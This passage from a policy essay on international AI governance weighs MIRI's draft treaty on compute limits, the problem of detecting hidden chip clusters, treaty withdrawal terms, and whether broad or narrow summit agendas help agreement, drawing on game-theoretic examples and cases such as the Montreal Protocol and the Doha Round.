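Supporters also argue that companies need one predictable rule. The Global Call's organisers say that a binding agreement would stop companies from escaping regulation by moving to countries with laxer rules. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the Council of Europe's convention, argues that international coordination is needed to keep national rules from fragmenting. A treaty would help with either problem only if its wording left governments little room to interpret it differently.

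The leading companies mostly set their own limits. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires it to halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Other companies set different thresholds, so a company that stops under its own rule may fall behind one that doesn't. Finke reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This is easy for an executive to say, but it is also what one would expect from companies in Gan's game, where a player can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

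Another argument is that a legal duty is more likely than a political promise to survive a change of government. Britain and the United States could redirect their AI safety institutes at once, but leaving a treaty usually takes longer. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal for three years after it entered into force, then required a year's notice, so no country could leave until around the 2020 US presidential election. These rules delayed a US government that opposed the agreement, but did not stop it from leaving. The United States later rejoined and, four years after that, gave notice again, when only the one-year notice period still applied.

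### Two proposals

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

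The central rule limits the computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover even runs no larger than some already completed, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods would otherwise make the computation limit meaningless. It leaves existing models in use and allows research on specialised systems, for instance in medicine.

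To check compliance, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and an international technical body would track new ones from the factory. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours of a formal decision, up to 20 times a year. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

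The weak point is that an executive council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The council also needs consensus to find that a party has violated the agreement. The two powers would still have inspectors at each other's declared sites and their own intelligence services, but if one of them cheated in secret, the other would have to respond alone, much as in Gan's model.

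States outside the agreement would fare worse, because members would deny them advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. Members could face sanctions and attacks too, but using these measures against outsiders raises a legal problem. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so members could agree not to retaliate against each other for such an attack, but their agreement could not make an attack on an outsider lawful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence, but lawyers disagree about how far that right covers attacks on a threat that has not yet materialised. The preface to an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty,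 with Annotations*, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law".

None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles is devoted to entry into force, so the draft doesn't settle how many ratifications it would need. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path to adoption, starting with a joint commitment by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would next open secure lines of communication and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after those steps. Even the most demanding treaty proposal therefore begins with declarations, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the final step does not exist.

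*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less drastic, "conditional" treaty. Developers could keep training models above a set amount of computation as long as they passed audits of the models, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. Governments would have to agree to much less when they signed. But the treaty would rely heavily on tests that are still immature, and on institutes that governments have already shown they can redirect.

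The proposals also disagree about what is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight, four of which set an absolute ceiling on training compute. MIRI sets it at 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a global "pause button" for training runs, sets it at 10²⁵, and the other two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's figure. Negotiators would have to choose a number without knowing the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

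### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding secret data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs large and unusual cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 chips has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and much of the rest is probably traceable, but that could still leave around a million unaccounted for. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, though a government that deliberately hid a site would make detection harder.

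MIRI's limits apply to clusters far smaller than satellites can detect. At half its rated speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which makes 16 a sensible threshold for monitoring. But 1,000 chips would reach the ceiling in less than a month, in a building that looks ordinary from above. Inspectors would therefore depend on informers, sales records and tracking new chips. Tracking is the most promising of these because a handful of companies make the essential parts. However, it works only for chips made after it begins, so each year of delay adds to the untracked chips that inspectors would have to find.

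A ban on research is even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to two facts that would help: researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and propose interviewing such people and checking where they work. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice. The growing use of AI to do AI research could make checking harder, because it leaves fewer people to interview, or easier, because it needs chips that inspectors can count.

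### Leaving the agreement

States can also leave treaties. Finke reviewed eight agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that they mostly specify how a single state may leave, not when the treaty has achieved its purpose. Withdrawal is less common than these clauses might suggest. North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no country has left the Biological Weapons Convention. But the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which shows that a major power may leave a treaty if it thinks the treaty prevents it from building something it wants.

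In the game, an announced exit does less damage than secret cheating. A country that gives notice warns its rival, so it can expect a payoff of 1.0 from a shared race instead of 3.2 from racing alone. This is a reason to require notice, but drafters disagree about how much. MIRI's draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends a first term of five years and only four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far. With such short notice, members could leave before a country outside the treaty caught up and overtook them.

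Harsher terms discourage governments from leaving but also from joining, and the agreement is of little use without both the United States and China. Finke's five-year term is a compromise between keeping members and attracting them. It is still about three times as long as the 19 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's example, so governments would have to find much cheaper ways to monitor each other long before the term ended.

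## The argument that broad agendas weaken agreements

MIRI's draft treaty aims only to stop anyone from building superintelligence too soon. The summit declarations cover many subjects, which critics often cite as a reason they commit governments to so little. Under a consensus rule, governments adopt a text only if nobody objects, so each participant has a veto. Each added issue may give a participant a new reason to use that veto. The drafters then soften the text until the least willing participant accepts it.

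The political scientist Arild Underdal set out the core of this argument in a 1980 book on international fisheries. Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program" holds that where cooperation needs the agreement of every significant party, governments will take only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". As Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), the law also assumes that the parties judge a measure "only on its own merits". If they can offer a reluctant government money or a favour on another subject, the law may not hold. Underdal later added that only a "pivotal" party, one that the agreement can't do without, has a real veto. Even the United States was not pivotal to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which entered into force although Washington had rejected it.

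Underdal's law ranks proposals from less to more ambitious and does not specify how many issues a text should cover. The case against broad agendas therefore depends on the further assumption that a new issue is more likely to create an objection than to remove one. A new issue can remove an objection through issue linkage, where a state that loses on one issue gains on another.

### A worked example

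Suppose countries A, B and C are negotiating a promise to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The promise is worth 2 to A and 1 each to B and C, so all three would sign. C then asks for a second promise, to share computing power. At full strength, this would be worth 1 to B and 2 to C, but it would leave A, which owns most of the computers, worse off by 3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
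| Incident reporting alone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharing computing power, at full strength | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Both promises, at full strength | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both promises, with sharing cut to two thirds | 0 | 1.67 | 2.33 |

A would lose 1 from the full package, so it refuses. If gains and losses shrink in proportion as the promise to share gets weaker, A's total is 2 − 3*s*, where *s* is the strength of the promise from 0 to 1. This is negative whenever *s* is above two thirds. The drafters can keep the strong promise and lose A, or cut it to two thirds of its strength or less and keep A. Adding the same issue can therefore lead to either a weak text that everyone signs or a stronger one that lacks an important signature.

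Softening the whole text evenly would make it vaguer without winning A's signature. If the drafters made both promises half as strong, A would still lose 0.5. They have to weaken the clause that A dislikes, but they may not know which one it is, or the host may want to keep it.

The two-thirds figure assumes that A's only alternative is no agreement. If A expects B and C to fall back on incident reporting alone, it can get 2 by waiting, so it will veto every version that includes computing power. Hovi and Sprinz make a related point with their own model, in which the order of voting decides which of two proposals wins unanimous support. So a country that dislikes an added issue is in a much stronger position if a narrow text is still available.

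With these numbers, sharing is also a pure transfer, since A loses exactly what B and C gain. If B and C gained more than A lost, they could compensate A and still be better off.

Giving every government a veto can make agreement harder, as a European case from the late 1980s shows. Talks on requiring catalytic converters in cars stalled over small cars while the European Community needed unanimity. After it switched to majority voting, governments agreed on an ambitious policy, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors helped. International bodies often cannot use majority voting. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the rule in practice in 79 per cent of cases.

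The AI summits are looser than this. Each government decides whether to endorse the declaration, and the host can publish it without the support of those that refuse, as France did in Paris, so a small country can't block the declaration by objecting. On frontier AI, the pivotal countries are probably the United States and China, so their objections should matter much more to drafters than anyone else's.

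### Time, expertise and blame

A broad agenda causes problems even if nobody refuses to agree. Each subject needs its own drafting, and usually the approval of a different ministry in each country. The summits have no permanent secretariat to share this work. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) also worried about who would host and attend. The first hosts knew a good deal about the safety of advanced AI, and later ones might know less. General topics such as misinformation would bring in many more technology companies, along with old disputes about regulating social media.

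Broad agendas also make it harder to hold anyone to a particular promise. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading AI companies promised to present their plans for managing severe risks at the next summit, in Paris. Many of them wrote plans, but *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that none presented its plan at the event and that they used the stage to talk about innovation and new products. Other organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on the plans in hotels around the city. France could still call the summit a success because it had announced €109 billion of private investment in AI. It would have had no other success to point to if the summit had covered only one subject.

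A broad agenda also makes refusals harder to interpret. When the United States declined to sign the Paris statement, CSIS reported that it objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Nobody outside the government could tell whether removing any one of these would have changed the decision. If a text covers only incident reporting, it is clear what a country that refuses to sign has rejected.

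### Complaints about the AI summits

As soon as the agenda grew, people began to say that the summits were losing focus. In CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw "some merit" in the criticism that extra topics had diluted what made Bletchley unusual. But they also pointed to a substantive result, the agreement to link national AI safety institutes. That agreement and the companies' promises were both separate from the summit's general declaration. The Seoul summit suggests that a broad summit can still produce specific commitments if it puts them in narrow texts of their own.

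Velasco and colleagues made a similar recommendation in a memo written shortly before the Paris summit. Their central proposal was to keep the summits focused on the most capable AI systems, because no other forum was dedicated to those systems. A separate track would deal with the public benefits of AI, but governments would put most of their political effort into the track on advanced AI. The memo's 30 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Duncan Snidal, did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

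The AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the argument most directly after the Paris summit, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought India would be mistaken to combine faster AI development, extreme risks, inclusion and present-day harms in one summit. People committed to these causes would come into conflict, and the result would "at best" be "watered down outputs". Any international deal needed American support, which Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to be easier to win with a narrower focus, since safety rules for a few advanced models would not require regulation across the whole economy.

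His account of Paris fits the worked example quite well. He cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text left out existential risk but kept the environment, and the United States refused to sign it. Britain also refused, partly because the text did too little on "harder questions around national security". Weakening a text can therefore lose signatures as well as gain them, if some governments want substance. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* (2025), from a news site that covers AI policy, called the statement "both substanceless and divisive".

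The Paris summit sidelined safety as well as adding other subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Stuart Russell called the statement's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". These criticisms concern the host's priorities. A summit devoted entirely to investment would have ignored safety just as much despite its narrow agenda, so the loss of safety in Paris is only weak evidence that a broad agenda caused it.

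New Delhi is a clearer case of breadth, because safety stayed on the agenda as one of seven themes. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), published shortly before the summit, predicted little concrete progress. In it, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, described a worry that the broadening would lead to "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He thought a good consultant would advise pushing one theme, or perhaps two. Velasco, also quoted in the article, more mildly called the agenda "very ambitious". Their views are not independent, since Miailhe co-wrote Velasco's memo. The summit's declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety", according to CEPA, another Washington think tank, whereas Bletchley's uses both repeatedly.

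Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in New Delhi, rejected the criticism and described the agenda as "quite wide and comprehensive". eTrade for all, a platform on digital trade and development, published an analysis that called Paris a success for moving the debate from safety towards innovation and the public good. Even some people who work on safety thought the earlier focus had a drawback. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the field had not done a good job of bringing developing countries into the conversation.

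Most of the people who complain about lost focus work on AI safety, the subject that lost space. Their complaint partly reflects their priorities, and someone who cared most about access to computing power could reasonably think Bletchley was too narrow. Some critics of the summits don't blame the agenda. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports criticism of New Delhi for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, quoted in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), blamed fragmented geopolitics and intense competition. Such rivalry would also make it difficult to agree on a single-issue text.

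### The Montreal Protocol

Older treaties offer better evidence, because governments have had time to carry them out. Velasco and colleagues attribute the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. In 1987 it covered eight chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and microchip cleaning, and three were halons, used in fire extinguishers. By 2011, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012), the parties had together cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent.

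Even a treaty covering only eight chemicals was hard to negotiate. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, the American negotiator Robert Reinstein describes a complete stalemate over how to measure emissions. The European Community wanted to limit only production. It exported about 40 per cent of what it made, so as the limits tightened it could have kept supplying its own users by cutting exports, leaving customers abroad short. The United States wanted to limit consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out that the treaty could limit both. Neither had permission to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. Reinstein was still overcoming objections from the US Environmental Protection Agency during the final week.

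A narrow subject also allowed the negotiators to use specialists well. In 1990, when somebody suggested controlling every form of the solvent trichloroethane, Reinstein asked the chemical industry's experts, who were sitting behind him. They explained that one form had different uses and did not harm the ozone layer. A delegation that had to cover seven themes could hardly bring such experts for each one.

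Governments added more chemicals to the Montreal Protocol in 1990 and 1992. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which industry had adopted as substitutes and which do little damage to ozone but warm the climate (IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives the full list). Because governments added chemicals in steps, an argument about a new one could not hold up the limits on the old ones. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the least enthusiastic government can block a rule before it is adopted, but if repeal needs unanimity, the most enthusiastic government can keep the rule afterwards. That favours starting with whatever governments can agree on and adding to it later.

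Montreal was less of a single-issue deal than this account suggests. Developing countries were largely absent from the talks in 1987, although the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. China and India would not join without financial and technical help. Dialogue Earth recounts that in 1990 industrialised countries agreed to stop using CFCs during the decade, and developing countries agreed to follow ten years later. The industrialised countries also agreed to pay into a Multilateral Fund to help with the cost. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund "pivotal" in getting developing countries to ratify, and reports that China received the most from it and India the second most. Members also put pressure on countries that had not ratified by banning trade in the chemicals with them and planning restrictions on products that contained the chemicals.

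So a narrow agenda was not enough to bring in poorer countries. But the fund paid to replace the same chemicals that the treaty controlled, and the trade ban protected the limits on them, so governments exchanged more things without regulating more subjects. Underdal's law leaves out this kind of side payment, which made reluctant governments willing to join without weakening the limits for everybody else. A narrow AI treaty might need something similar, such as money or computing power for countries that agree to inspections.

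The Montreal Protocol had advantages besides its narrow scope. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public, and companies such as DuPont were already working on substitutes. Governments could also vote if consensus failed. The parent convention, for instance, allows three quarters of the parties present and voting to adopt an amendment. Given these advantages, the protocol's success doesn't show how much its narrow scope contributed.

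### The Doha Round

The World Trade Organization took nearly the opposite approach in the Doha Round, launched in November 2001. Members combined farm trade, a hard subject on its own, with seven other sets of negotiations. The WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* describes virtually every item as part of an indivisible whole, under the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Trade officials call this a single undertaking. Before the round started, members had already raised around 100 issues about how to carry out earlier agreements.

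A ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in 2003, and members did not settle the agenda until mid-2004. After twelve years of negotiations, the agricultural economist Matthews saw "no realistic prospect" of concluding the round as a single undertaking in the near future, though he argued against abandoning it.

The rule held back even the parts on which members were making progress, such as phasing out export subsidies for farm products and simplifying customs procedures. Members could finish these only by taking them out of the package. They adopted a separate agreement on customs procedures in December 2013, and in December 2015 they agreed to end the export subsidies. This is perhaps the best evidence for the argument, because the issues and the need for consensus stayed the same, and the main change was that governments no longer had to settle everything at once. Still, these may have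 been the easiest items, and harder disputes about farm support remained unresolved.

Large packages can produce agreement. The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiation before Doha, also used a single undertaking, and it ended in 1994 with the agreement that created the WTO. By the time of Doha, more countries were taking part and several developing economies had become much more powerful. A discussion paper for the G20 (2015) attributed the WTO's difficulties to "more issues, more players, more public scrutiny", and there is no good way to separate the effects of the three. Wilkinson doubts that the end of the package was simply a failure, arguing that the single undertaking had become dysfunctional mainly for industrialised countries, which replaced it with a quicker system that suited them better.

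No AI summit has made agreement on one issue depend on agreement on all the others, as the Doha trade talks did. A country that ignores one of New Delhi's voluntary initiatives can still take part in another, so the declaration's breadth can't have caused the kind of failure seen in Doha. If breadth weakened the declaration, it did so by diluting it. Doha is more relevant to a future AI treaty in which, say, limits on training would take effect only if governments also agreed on access to chips and protection for workers.

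### More issues or more members

Paris was also much larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. The British government had capped its summit at 100 people representing 30 countries. Laura Caroli, who wrote CSIS's account of Paris, thought that the wider participation "made reaching a consensus much more difficult". Wider participation could have that effect even at a summit with only one item on its agenda.

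The usual argument that larger groups agree on less is that they include less committed countries. If eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit, with country 1 wanting the strictest limit and country 11 the loosest, country 6 gets its preferred limit because it is in the middle. If only countries 1 to 5 vote, country 3 gets its preferred limit, which is stricter. A small group of committed countries therefore seems to cooperate more deeply than a large one.

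Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this conclusion depends on everyone having the same limit. In Gilligan's model, a treaty can set a different limit for each country. In one example, four fairly clean countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a dirtier one would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among only the clean countries reduces the total to about 3.5, while one that also includes the dirtier country reduces it to about 2.2.

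Adding the reluctant dirty country makes the treaty deeper overall. That country gets lenient terms and cuts its pollution only from 2 to 1.34, but the cut benefits the others, so the country proposing the treaty can ask more of them in return. Three of the clean countries cut their pollution to 0.11 each, compared with 0.33 when they cooperate without the dirty one. The proposer allows itself slightly more pollution, 0.51 instead of 0.47.

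Gilligan's result is limited by the model's assumption that no treaty starts until every invited country accepts it. The dirty country would prefer to be left out, but under this rule it can't refuse and still benefit from the others' cuts. A real country in that position might stay away, which is why Montreal's trade restrictions on outsiders mattered. Gilligan also studied only the number of members, using a model with a single issue, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the claim that more issues weaken a text.

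Later research has not settled whether there is a trade-off between an agreement's depth and its number of members. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) consider this idea too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off appears when a large group of countries makes its first trade agreement, but they do not expect it in follow-up agreements.

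The AI summits are closer to the case where having many countries causes trouble, because every government endorses the same text. A treaty could avoid this by placing strict duties on countries where companies train frontier models and light ones on the rest, much as the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to comply.

Velasco and colleagues would separate the groups instead. They suggest 16 possible members for the track on advanced AI, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, and would open the track on public benefits to many more. Velasco told Transformer that an AI superpower has no obvious incentive to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. He and his colleagues recognise that countries outside the core group may see it as exclusive or biased. Their proposal would also shrink both the agenda and the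 membership, so if the core group reached a stronger agreement, it would be hard to tell which change had helped.

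## The argument that broad agendas make agreement possible

In the incident-reporting example, adding computing power to the text made country A withdraw its support, because A lost as much by sharing as the others gained. With different numbers, the same addition can win over a country that would otherwise refuse. Suppose country A leads in AI and country C has no advanced AI companies. A wants every country to require safety tests before powerful models go on sale there. C would find the tests expensive to run, but it wants access to A's computing power.

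| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing alone | 3 | −1 |
| Access to computing power alone | −1 | 3 |
| Both in one text | 2 | 2 |

Under a consensus rule, C vetoes a text on testing alone, and A vetoes a text on access alone. If one text covers both issues, each country gains 2, so both sign without weakening either promise.

A could also pay C to accept testing. A payment of 2 would leave each country with a gain of 1, which is worse for both than the package, because granting access lowers A's gain by only 1 and raises C's by 3, whereas money is worth about the same to both. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes payments and issue linkage as probably the most popular proposals for getting many countries to join an agreement.

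The idea comes from the economics of trade, in which two people exchange goods because each values the other's more. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied it to diplomacy. They were adding to the view that countries link issues to use their strength on one to get their way on another, which they thought explained most of the well-known linkages of the time. Both kinds of linkage put two issues into one deal, so it can be hard to tell from the deal's text alone which kind produced it.

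Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. Adding an issue can create or enlarge the "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but it can also shrink or destroy it. Suppose C now asks for control over how foreign companies use its national data to train models, which would add 1 to C's gain and subtract 3 from A's. The package of three issues then gives C a gain of 3 and A a loss of 1, so A refuses. Dropping the data clause makes agreement possible again.

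### What the trade depends on

The two countries must have different priorities, so that each gives up something it values less than what it receives. Whether A gains therefore depends on how much it loses by sharing access to its computing power. Sharing spare time on older machines might be a very small loss. Sharing the newest chips, which A's own companies also want, could be a loss of 3 or more, and then A gains nothing from the package. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI agreement should include computing power is about what exactly the leading countries would have to share.

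A must also want something that C can provide. The example assumes that testing in C is worth 3 to A, which is plausible if companies could train or release dangerous models there. If C has no large data centres and only a small market, its promise may be worth almost nothing to A, which would then have no reason to offer anything in return.

Then both countries have to do what they promised. Suppose C starts testing at once and A promises access later. If C puts the chance of getting that access at *p*, its expected gain is 3*p* − 1, so it should sign only if *p* is above one third. A has a motive to break its promise, because once the tests are running it gets 3 by keeping its computers to itself and only 2 by sharing them. C can protect itself by threatening to stop testing if A doesn't share. Over two years, A then gets 2 + 2 = 4 if it keeps its promise, but only 3 if it cheats in the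 first year, because it gets nothing in the second. The threat fails if C can't take back its contribution, for example because it has already passed on the information that A wanted.

A non-binding text makes this condition harder to meet, since neither side has any obligation to the other. Governments can reduce this problem by exchanging concessions in stages, so that neither side has ever given much more than it has received.

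### Why governments widen an agreement

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal asked more generally when governments will choose a wide scope. They offered three answers, which they called conjectures because they had not formally derived them.

They expect scope to grow as more states with more varied interests take part. Differing interests don't help by themselves and may cause conflict, but they give states something to trade. For instance, rich countries that want environmental protection often link it to development and technology when they need poorer countries to join.

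They also expect an agreement's scope to grow when its benefits go mainly to a few states and its burdens fall on others. Adding a second issue can then compensate the losers. They count the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example, because it offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

Their last conjecture is that when states have strong reasons to break a promise, linking it to another subject can create a penalty for cheating. For example, the US government may find it easier to resist domestic pressure for a tariff on European wine if it knows that Europe would retaliate against American beef.

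Frontier AI seems to fit all three conjectures, which suggests that a serious agreement on it would cover more than one subject. But Koremenos and colleagues argue that states don't link every issue because a wide scope makes bargaining harder and lets one dispute hold up everything else, as later happened in the Doha Round. They conclude that rational states add issues until the next one would add about as much difficulty as benefit. This explains why both single-issue treaties and huge packages exist, but a summit host can't use it to work out whether seven themes are too many.

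### The Law of the Sea

One of the most ambitious attempts at linkage was the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which about 160 countries negotiated between 1973 and 1982. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their warships and submarines to keep moving freely through narrow straits. Coastal states wanted control of fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Developing countries also wanted a share of the minerals on the deep ocean floor, which their own companies could not reach. The convention gave each group much of what it wanted, and a state has to accept nearly all of its 320 articles or none of them.

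Bargaining only partly explains why these subjects were combined. Koremenos and colleagues point out that negotiators could not separate jurisdiction over the sea from fishing rights and the coastal environment. Other subjects had little in common and were linked partly by the idea that the oceans held a "common heritage of mankind".

The package took nine years to negotiate, and the United States then voted against it. It objected mainly to the seabed rules, which would have obliged mining companies to transfer technology to a new international enterprise and to developing countries. In 1983 President Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone for the United States anyway and announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on navigation, so it got most of what it had wanted from the bargain without accepting the seabed rules.

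The convention entered into force only in November 1994. By then governments had agreed to rewrite the seabed rules, removing compulsory technology transfer. Most industrialised countries then joined, though the United States still has not ratified it.

Linkage produced a treaty with about 170 parties, and the 200-mile zones were a large and lasting gain for coastal states, many of them poor. But the promise of technology was dropped. Navies could use the straits immediately, while commercial mining of the deep seabed was still far off, so the technology was due last and was the easiest part of the deal to withhold. Developing countries that now ask for technology transfer in AI therefore have reason to want it early.

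### Patents for market access

The Uruguay Round of trade talks contained a bargain closer to the AI example, because one side wanted rules and the other wanted access. The United States, Europe and Japan wanted all members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks to a common minimum standard. Developing countries mostly imported patented goods, and several, led by India and Brazil, resisted. Developing countries wanted rich countries to abolish quotas on imported clothing and textiles and to reduce support for their own farmers. The 1994 package covered intellectual property, textiles and farm support.

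Koremenos and colleagues explain that, although an organisation for intellectual property already existed, the countries with the most patents moved the subject to the World Trade Organization because it offered better enforcement. A country that breaks the patent rules can now face penalties on its exports of unrelated goods, much as their conjecture about cheating predicts.

Again, the two halves of the bargain took effect at different times. Most developing countries had to apply the bulk of the intellectual property rules by 2000, but importing countries had until 2005 to abolish their clothing quotas and could leave about half of the affected trade until the final day. The patent rules also raised fears about the price of medicines, especially for HIV, and in 2001 trade ministers had to declare that the rules should not prevent members from protecting public health.

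Some countries also agreed under pressure. In 1988 the United States had put tariffs on Brazilian goods in a dispute about drug patents. When the round ended, the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement, so a country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. This looks more like the linkage from strength that Tollison and Willett described than a trade between equals. If C would end up 2 worse off than before by refusing, it will sign a package that leaves it only 1 worse off. Widespread acceptance therefore shows that the package was better than being shut out, but it does not show that every country gained from it.

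### Countries without frontier AI

People who want a broader AI agenda more often appeal to legitimacy than to the chance to trade concessions. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a statement from a group of former presidents, prime ministers and other public figures, calls for "a more inclusive global dialogue on AI governance" and for AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. Yoshua Bengio signed it, although he also co-wrote the memo that urged the summits to concentrate on the most capable systems. These positions are compatible if different forums handle different subjects, and The Elders see an "essential role" for the UN.

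Their statement lists three urgent areas: peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment. These make the agenda broader, but all three are about harm, so they don't offer a country like C the computing power it wants.

Developing countries have a different emphasis. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It holds that talks on governing AI are legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice. Its demands include finance for infrastructure, compulsory sharing of knowledge and technology, and national control of training data. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) criticised the summits for a narrow focus on "AI safety", though that criticism fits the Bletchley summit better than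 the New Delhi one. It wanted the UN to go further and address harms such as the exploitation of workers who label data.

A practical argument underlies the one about fairness. A government without frontier AI has little to gain by signing a text about frontier risk alone. It has no leading companies to restrain, and it benefits from other countries making their models safer whether or not it signs. Yet Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which was mainly about frontier AI but required almost nothing of them. The argument would matter more for a treaty that required such countries to inspect data centres or give up cheap access to a banned model.

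How much their support matters depends on the agreement. A worldwide limit on training needs their support, because companies could otherwise move to a country outside it. But the hardest part of any such deal is persuading the United States and China to restrain themselves, and giving Kenya more computing power does little to persuade either.

### The Geneva dialogue

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the largest attempt so far to discuss all of this in one place. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs reported more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure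 of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

The consultations beforehand suggest, but do not establish, that priorities differ in the way linkage requires. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Linkage depends on governments disagreeing with one another about what matters most, and an average across all governments doesn't show whether they do.

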